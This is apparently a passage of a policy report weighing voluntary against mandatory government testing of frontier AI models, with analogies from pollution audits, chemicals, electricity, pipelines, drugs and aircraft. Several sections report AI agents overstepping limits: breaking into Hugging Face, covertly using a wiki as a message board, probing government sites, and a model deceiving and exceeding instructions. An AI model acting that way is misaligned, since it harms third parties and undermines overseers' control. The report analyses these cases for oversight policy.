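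Two of the 30 questions come closest to pre-deployment scrutiny. One is whether the company gave the government unpublished information, and the other is whether its red-teaming covered every listed risk, including hacking. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got either point. They earned the first through their 2024 testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor.

The scoring could also be too generous. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta earned its child-protection point by working with child-safety groups, though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed the company's behavior, because the company may have promised what it was already doing.

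### The Seoul frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks that say how much risk is intolerable and what the company will do if a model reaches that point. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

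Anyone can check whether a signatory has published a framework, and by late 2025 eight of the twenty had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six of the eight. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed but appear on neither of the paper's lists. The six include France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is one of the open-weight models that CAISI tested for hacking ability.

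Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, as the researchers acknowledge. But a company that copied the best existing version of each provision would score 54%, three times the median.

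Many of the frameworks are also so vague that they are hard to violate. They often say that a company "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and don't make clear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, so a vaguer framework carries less legal risk for the company.

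The SaferAI scores measure only documents, so a careful company that writes little will score lower than a careless one that writes well. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without an independent audit. The ranking also depends on what is measured. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard covering a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest, having helped write the framework it ranked third, from the Emirati company G42.

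### Promises that companies rewrote

The latest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta came fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the weakened pledges depend on what competitors do. A company that edits its pledge before reaching the threshold hasn't strictly broken it, but a promise to stop gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive. Companies can also have legitimate reasons to revise a framework, but Stelling and colleagues complain that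 they seldom explain their changes well enough for outsiders to tell which revisions are justified.

When companies make pledges that depend on what their competitors do, that is a better reason to adopt a rule that binds everyone than to conclude that these companies don't care about safety.

In the index, the institute also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use, rather than afterwards. The advice looks prescient because, five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders can evidently learn something about a company's conduct from public documents.

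Still, there are reasons to discount the grades somewhat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Five companies answered the institute's survey and four did not. All three companies that failed were among those four, so some of their low marks may reflect missing answers. Mistral replied that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

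### Restraint without an order

Companies have sometimes held back when no law required it. The best-known example is Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview off general sale. OpenAI also held back several times between July and September.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company also put automated monitors on its riskier training and tests. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, a substantial amount for a company that is usually short of it.

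The slowdown of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company keeping a specific promise. On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and it did so. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI kept this promise, although the Future of Life Institute had just criticised it and other companies for weakening their pledges.

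But the delay was short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days later, starting with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI itself had decided the safeguards were ready.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. The news came out the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI said it would build later versions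 of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on these failings.

Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but thinks no private company should be making this decision, because a competitor may choose differently. That seems right, but a government tester working under the June order might not have caught the problem, because the order's threshold does not cover conduct.

Anthropic also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company revealed the pause at the start of September.

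Companies may have had commercial reasons for some of this restraint. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argues that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had already left. Employees can pressure a company effectively when skilled people are scarce, but only if they know about a problem and care enough to leave.

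### Late reports and missed warnings

xAI's framework committed the company to sharing the results of its safety evaluations. It then released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish such results. Stelling and colleagues add that a draft of the framework had set specific thresholds, and that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out. Google was late rather than silent in the same year, publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after people could use the model, which it had labelled experimental.

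OpenAI's lapses in 2026 were more serious. Weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff caught some agents misusing its network, but the company kept testing agents. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. This rule might well have stopped the run that staff flagged on 27 June but allowed to continue.

OpenAI was also slow to tell people what its agents had done. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used the wiki as a message board. Jackson says OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that agents had accessed government medical data. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case they found keys that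 software developers use to retrieve Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company warned the agencies involved and halted training again within hours of the disclosure.

These delays seem inconsistent with the 2023 commitment to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. But that commitment has no deadline, so it is hard to say whether or when OpenAI broke it. A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours would make it clear when a report was late.

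Other changes are harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a reorganisation that looks like a retreat, but also gives the argument for it, which is that other staff can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget about them.

### Who agreed to government testing

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing in May 2026, 21 months after OpenAI and Anthropic did and a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview. By 23 June, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. That day, according to Reuters, the New York Times reported that the administration was emailing Meta to press it to submit its models. The Times cited four people familiar with the confidential request.

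Meta used to publish the weights of its main models, so officials could download and test them after release. It did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, which it launched in April, so the government couldn't run its own tests on a version with the safeguards removed unless Meta cooperated. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) suggests that Meta had commercial reasons to keep its newest designs private, and mentions a breach that had put its training secrets at risk. Meta did not give these reasons. Its spokesman said that the company shared the administration's goals and expected to sign soon.

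Meta seems to have suffered little for refusing. It had already released Muse Spark, no agency fined it or restricted the model, and the visible consequences were some emails and an embarrassing news story. Anthropic, which had signed almost two years earlier, fared worse that month because of the export controls, although these had nothing to do with refusing a test. A company comparing the two cases could reasonably have concluded that refusing would do it little harm.

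The pressure may still have worked slowly. Meta attended the August meeting on the testing framework and signed the September accord, although neither step commits it to handing over a model.

### Do the right companies volunteer?

If the safest companies volunteer and the riskiest do not, a voluntary scheme can have an excellent record and still miss most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers volunteer and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while a fifth refuses and has a 5% chance. If testing removes a quarter of each developer's risk, testing the fifth alone would remove more risk (1.25 percentage points) than testing all four volunteers (1 percentage point in total).

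The scorecards give some support to this worry.

| Company | First testing agreement | 2023 commitments | Seoul framework | Rank in 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | 83% | 33% | 2nd |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | 80% | 34% | 1st |
| Google | May 2026 | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | May 2026 | Did not sign | 16% | 7th |
| Meta | None by 23 June 2026 | 67% | 21% | 4th |

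The first two companies to agree to testing also lead on all three measures. Wang and colleagues likewise found that earlier White House signatories scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had over 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better.

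The pattern isn't perfect, because xAI agreed to testing before Meta did but has a much worse record on most measures. Some of the differences between companies also have little to do with good faith. Several low scorers in the White House study, such as Salesforce and Palantir, don't mainly develop frontier models, and some of the promises hardly applied to them.

Testing willing companies covers a large part of the present danger, because two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, make the models that have done best in public hacking tests, and OpenAI's agents caused the worst known incident. This is another reason to doubt that willing companies need testing least. In June, a mandate would have covered only one more large American developer, Meta. Its main value would be to cover companies that catch up later and to keep the present volunteers from leaving when a test becomes inconvenient.

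### Who can check?

Researchers could score the 2023 commitments and the Seoul frameworks because both were public. They can't do the same for the August 2026 testing framework because the White House has not published its text or list of participants. Wang and colleagues' method counts only public evidence, so it would give the same score of zero to a company that handed over every model for the full 30 days but published no evidence and to a company that never replied to the NSA.

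Wang and colleagues propose that companies report publicly, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each promise and what they changed because of it. For the September accord, those reports would come at the end of March 2027, two months after the accord's last deadline. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists the steps it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments. Such a page is the company's own account, but it gives critics specific claims to check.

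Members of Congress have had limited success in getting more information through letters, which cannot compel an answer. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI about the July incidents on 10 August and requested its logs. OpenAI replied three weeks later without them, and a second letter from Representative Casar's office (2026) called the response insufficient. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation into the break-in and limited it to one week of data.

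Officials could fix part of this without revealing anything about the benchmark. Once a year, the agencies could publish how many models developers have offered them and how long they had each one.

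## What other industries show about voluntary and mandatory oversight

Each company in the September accord has promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired their own auditors, until a randomised experiment tested what happened when someone else chose and paid the auditors. The evidence from the American chemical, electricity, pipeline, medicine and aircraft industries is based on weaker research designs, but it bears more directly on whether oversight should be voluntary or mandatory.

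### Who pays the auditor?

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings.

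Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
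- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and other particles, but the back-checks found 59% of readings above it. Auditors often reported particle readings just under the limit.

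| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and back-checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better people alone does not explain the improvement.

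Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the drop at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the average effect by a third to almost a half, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

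Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 but did not implement it until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. Software now assigns the auditors.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how well any one of them would work alone. The results are strong evidence for making auditors independent, but no evidence about whether to make audits compulsory, because both groups of plants had to be audited. They do show that a compulsory audit can be nearly useless if the company picks the auditor.

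### Independent auditors for six AI companies

The accord could borrow the Gujarat design without a new law. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors at random. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Some of them already work for one of the companies or would have to handle the secrets of several.

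Back-checks look easier. CAISI, for example, could repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. Suppose an auditor has falsified five results, and repeating a test always exposes a false one. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. With ten false results, it is about 89%. But this works only for tests that a second team can repeat, such as a test of whether an agent can escape from its test environment. The accord's auditors have to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", without a legal limit like the one a pollution reading can be compared with.

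Gujarat's regulator also received the reports and could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants, so plants had reason to fear an honest auditor. The accord does not entitle the government to see an audit. The findings would go to the company's own directors, who might act on them, but more truthful reports would probably change less than they did in Gujarat.

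AI companies also change their products much faster than textile mills do. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, a company that audits its models once a year would release about three between audits. They argue that audits of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, while audits of access controls and of who can stop a release stay useful for longer. They add that using the company's own staff reduces the risk of leaks but raises doubts about independence. The accord's yearly work might therefore suit controls and management, with separate testers examining each new model.

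### Responsible Care and the missing sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies found that the public blamed the whole industry, and in 1989 their trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for how far a company must cut its emissions. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel members that ignored the code, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade.

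King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that federal law required factories to report. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each of 3,606 facilities with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly.

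The gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. That check depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The results are better evidence that the code failed to help than that it did harm. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the trend alone could have made the code look like a great success.

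One objection is that companies expecting trouble with their emissions might have been more eager to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting whether a company would join partly from conditions at its other plants, which should affect its decision but not pollution at the plant under study. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they too found no reduction from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9% relative to similar non-members, enough to cancel about a year of average progress.

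Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power, where American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had far fewer companies, and they competed less. King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes use outside pressure and often third-party checks.

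The September accord falls between these two cases. It has required an outside auditor from the start, while Responsible Care had no third-party certification until 2002. It also has only six members, so a single failure would be easy to notice. But the companies compete fiercely, and an auditor who finds something alarming has no established way to report it to a regulator.

Researchers could tell that Responsible Care was failing only because the law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. AI has no comparable record covering every developer. A country that wants to find out whether voluntary testing works may therefore need to require some disclosure first.

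### A voluntary programme with a number and a date

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a more promising voluntary programme, called 33/50, in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Roughly 1,300 companies joined. They faced no penalty for missing the targets or dropping out, and the main reward was good publicity. Releases across the country had halved by 1994, a year early. The EPA reported that participants cut their releases by 51%, compared with 38% for other companies.

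Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), were less impressed. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that about 40% of the cuts reported up to 1992 came before the programme began, and about 26% came from companies that never joined. Because these shares may overlap, between 34% and 60% of the reported cuts were made by participants after the programme began, and participants would probably have made some of those anyway.

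Later researchers disagree about the effect:

- Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Facilities that made their own commitment did no better than those that did not. This comparison would miss any improvement that a parent company made at all its facilities.
- *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* found that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster than others. The effect looked weaker when the researchers used data on whole companies.
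- Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 facilities. They estimated that participants cut toxicity-weighted releases by as much as 66% during the programme and by another 20 to 30% after it ended. Participants also adopted more changes that prevented waste in the first place, which could explain why the cuts lasted.

33/50 probably did some good, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Unlike Responsible Care, it set numerical targets and deadlines for named chemicals. Congress had also tightened the law on toxic air pollution in 1990, so some participants may have been preparing for rules they expected anyway, as theories of agreements under threat would predict.

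A comparable promise for AI would be easy to write. Each company could commit to offering the government every model above the hacking threshold for at least 20 days, and officials could publish how many they received. That number would measure cooperation rather than safety. Nobody can yet count the attacks that a test prevented, whereas the EPA could count pounds of benzene.

### Electricity: binding rules that companies could interpret

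On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost electricity. Power lines had sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in a utility's control room. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time.

A joint US and Canadian task force recommended binding standards for the electricity industry, and Congress provided for them in 2005. The industry's reliability organisation, NERC, writes the standards, and the federal energy regulator approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007, and the regulator approved cybersecurity standards in January 2008.

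The early cyber rules let each utility decide which of its assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer complained that only 31% of the companies answering a survey had identified even one. Compliance was mandatory, but many companies had decided that the rules hardly applied to them. A later version, in force since 2016, classifies equipment by fixed criteria. Congress would face the same problem as the early rules if it let AI developers decide which models were dangerous enough to submit.

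No good public total exists for what utilities spend on these rules. Electricity customers ultimately pay for NERC's own budget, which covers all its reliability work and has passed $100 million a year. Many utilities are regulated monopolies that can recover their compliance costs through approved prices. An AI company would find it harder to pass on the cost of a delay, since its customers can switch to a competitor.

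It is difficult to establish whether the grid is now harder to hack. No known cyberattack has cut off electricity to American customers, either before or since the rules took effect. Inspectors do find problems. In 2019 NERC fined an unnamed utility $10 million for 127 violations of the cyber standards. It could not have done so without binding rules, but the case also shows that a company can break such rules many times before anyone makes it stop.

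### Pipelines: from voluntary reviews to orders in three weeks

Until 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines. Congress's auditors reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security staff had at one point fallen to one person. They also found that at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities, much as the utilities had done.

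On 7 May 2021 criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, and demanded a ransom. They had broken in about a week earlier with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second form of identification. The company shut its pipeline for five days and paid about $4.4 million. It had postponed a voluntary TSA security review and had not yet undergone it when the attack came. Its chief executive blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move. Nobody knows whether the review would have found the account.

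TSA issued its first binding directive within three weeks. It required operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and check their defences for gaps. A second directive that July ordered specific protective measures. Operators complained that some of these suited office computers better than the equipment that runs pipelines, and a year later TSA let companies propose their own ways of meeting its security goals.

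In November 2024 TSA proposed permanent rules for pipelines, railways and some bus companies, estimated to cost about $2 billion over ten years. There is little public evidence of what its earlier directives have achieved. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that TSA needed to track companies' progress better. The clearest gain is probably in reporting, because operators now have a deadline for telling the government about an incident.

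TSA could act in weeks because Congress had already given it emergency powers over transport security. For the grid, Congress first had to pass a law, and the first binding standards came 46 months after the blackout. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of task AI models can finish alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow over 46 months by a factor of 2<sup>46/4.7</sup>, or nearly 900. This is not a forecast, but it is a strong argument for passing a law that lets an agency set and revise the tests before a disaster happens. The pipeline directives also show that rules written in a hurry may need rewriting.

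Both sets of rules bind the likely victims of an attack, whereas a testing mandate would bind the companies that make the tools. The rules are therefore better evidence for the defensive half of the June order than for compulsory testing. A utility that must install patches promptly is safer whichever model an attacker uses, including a foreign open-weight one.

### Drug approval and the cost of waiting

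The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the licensing system that critics of AI regulation mention most often. Since 1962, a company has had to prove that a new drug is both safe and effective before selling it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that the loss to patients exceeded the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in countries without one.

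A 1992 change in drug regulation gives better evidence about the effects of delay. Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet review deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to Congress's auditors. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe.

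Those figures support the objection that review can cause deaths by keeping a useful product from people who need it. But the FDA kept its power to refuse approval throughout, so a shortage of reviewers caused much of the earlier delay. A licensing system for AI with too few testers could easily cause similar delays. Fees could pay for more testers, although an agency that depends on fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them.

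Deadlines can also make reviews worse. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline had safety problems more often than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, so the finding is only suggestive. If it is right, officials with 30 days to test a model may do their least careful work in the last few days.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on time, because most of the delay in releasing a drug comes from years of clinical trials, while testers can run existing hacking tests in days or weeks. With 110 days between major AI releases, a 14-month review would span almost four of them, so a licensing system as slow as the FDA's would approve models that were already out of date. Critics are right to fear that outcome, but a 30-day test would take less than a third of the time between releases.

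The case for checking an open-weight hacking model before release is stronger than it is for many drugs, because the model can harm people who never use it and no one can withdraw it once it is released. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it.

### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows how a mandate can fail even when the regulator has the power to refuse approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers in the United States. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

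The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, overseen by a few dozen FAA staff. A House committee's 2020 investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The employees doing certification work knew enough to find a flaw, but their careers depended on a company that was racing to catch up with Airbus.

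Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during flight testing, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. AI testers face a similar risk if a developer keeps training a model after handing it over for testing.

The regulator's own judgement also failed, which shows that a legal power to stop a dangerous product is useful only if officials are willing to use it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries had done so.

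Delegation is tempting because the alternative is expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. The system's wider safety record is also very good. From 2009 until January 2025, no large American airline had a crash on a passenger flight that killed more than one person. Certification was only one reason, alongside the work of airlines, pilots and crash investigators, but it would be wrong to judge delegation by the 737 MAX alone.

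The FAA can draw on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering standards. AI testers have neither, so they are less likely to notice when a company's staff have accepted a weak argument. If the law required testing but the government had too few testers, the shortage would probably push officials to delegate the work to company staff anyway. In practice, the required testing would then be much like the checks done by the accord's internal team.

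Some proposals recommend placing government examiners inside AI companies. The government would pay these examiners and decide their promotions, whereas Boeing does both for its delegates, the employees who act for the FAA. If Congress relied on company staff instead, it could copy its 2020 aviation reforms, under which the FAA approves the individuals who act for it and managers who interfere with their work face penalties.

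## How industry influence and public opinion bear on the choice

Boeing influenced its own certification through employees whom the FAA let it appoint. AI companies can have influence earlier, while the federal government is still deciding whether to require testing. In May 2026, objections from parts of the industry helped delay the White House order and probably shortened the review it called for. But the draft was already voluntary, and two of the leading developers supported it. Polls suggest that most Americans want stricter rules, though few seem to base their vote on the issue.

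### The signing that Trump cancelled

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down in late March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, but he still had influence with the president. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, summarising a Washington Post account, reports that three officials briefed Sacks on the draft order and that he signalled he could accept it. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited company leaders to a signing the next afternoon.

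That night Sacks began to object. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, and that federal review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start.

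Sacks had said similar things in public, which makes the anonymous accounts of his call easier to believe. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) quotes a podcast from that month in which Sacks accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate but said government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public. His description of the companies was reasonable in May, but by mid-November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which had beaten the UK's hardest cyber range.

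Reports about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are more doubtful. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the two men and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk said that this was false, that he still didn't know what the order said, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation with Trump also came after Trump had declined to sign.

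Axios reported only that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That could be true even if Musk's and Meta's denials are accurate, because Trump decided on Thursday morning and could have spoken with two of the men afterward. Semafor's account, however, contradicts the denials.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Trump disliked parts of the order | His own statement to reporters |
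| Sacks called Trump and objected | Unnamed people, including a senior White House official; Sacks did not respond to Politico |
| Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop the signing | Unnamed people; Musk and Meta deny it |
| Companies wanted a 14-day review | Three unnamed people |
| The calls caused the cancellation | The White House official's opinion, and the timing |

The industry was divided. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company believed in working with the government on safety. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured the voluntary system. At first, the order was most likely to cover these two companies' models.

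Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was also partly because several chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send someone more junior.

### Did Trump need persuading?

One of Axios' sources said the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and the day after the cancellation he told Burns, Miller and Haslett, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself" (*Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*).

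Trump's general dislike of regulation explains why he was easy to persuade, but it doesn't explain the timing well. He presumably disliked regulation just as much on Wednesday, when his staff sent out the invitations. He may not have looked closely at the text until Thursday, in which case his account could be literally true. But a dislike of regulation also doesn't explain why he signed nearly the same text twelve days later.

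WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes those twelve days, again citing unnamed sources. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials that the White House couldn't put it off forever, because models were getting more powerful. Sacks joined a meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump approved the order after that meeting because he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

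If that is right, industry support mattered both when Trump refused to sign and when he agreed to. The companies had no formal veto, but a president who waits for the industry to agree is unlikely to impose a requirement that most of it opposes. Most plausibly, Sacks's call determined when Trump balked in May, and the call worked because of Trump's own views.

### What changed between the draft and the signed order

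Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces a leaked copy of the draft in full. The text that the White House published in June differs from the draft in two substantive ways.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | The director of NIST is consulted | The Commerce Secretary is consulted, through the director of NIST |
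| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing | Section 3 does not authorise it | The same words |
| Deciding which models are covered | Director of the NSA | The same |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government together | The same |

The draft's maximum was 90 days, some companies wanted 14, and the final figure was 30, so the companies got 79% of the cut they asked for. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a law firm's briefing, calls the change a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions, though the result is much closer to the industry's position. It is a fairly safe inference that the industry's request influenced the final figure, given how close the two are.

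Nobody has reported that companies asked for the Commerce secretary to be added. One of Politico's sources said industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, and the draft already gave the NSA the main decision. Kahn relays a report that Commerce, which houses CAISI, was fighting to keep its lead in testing models. Adding the secretary therefore looks more like a concession within the government than one to industry.

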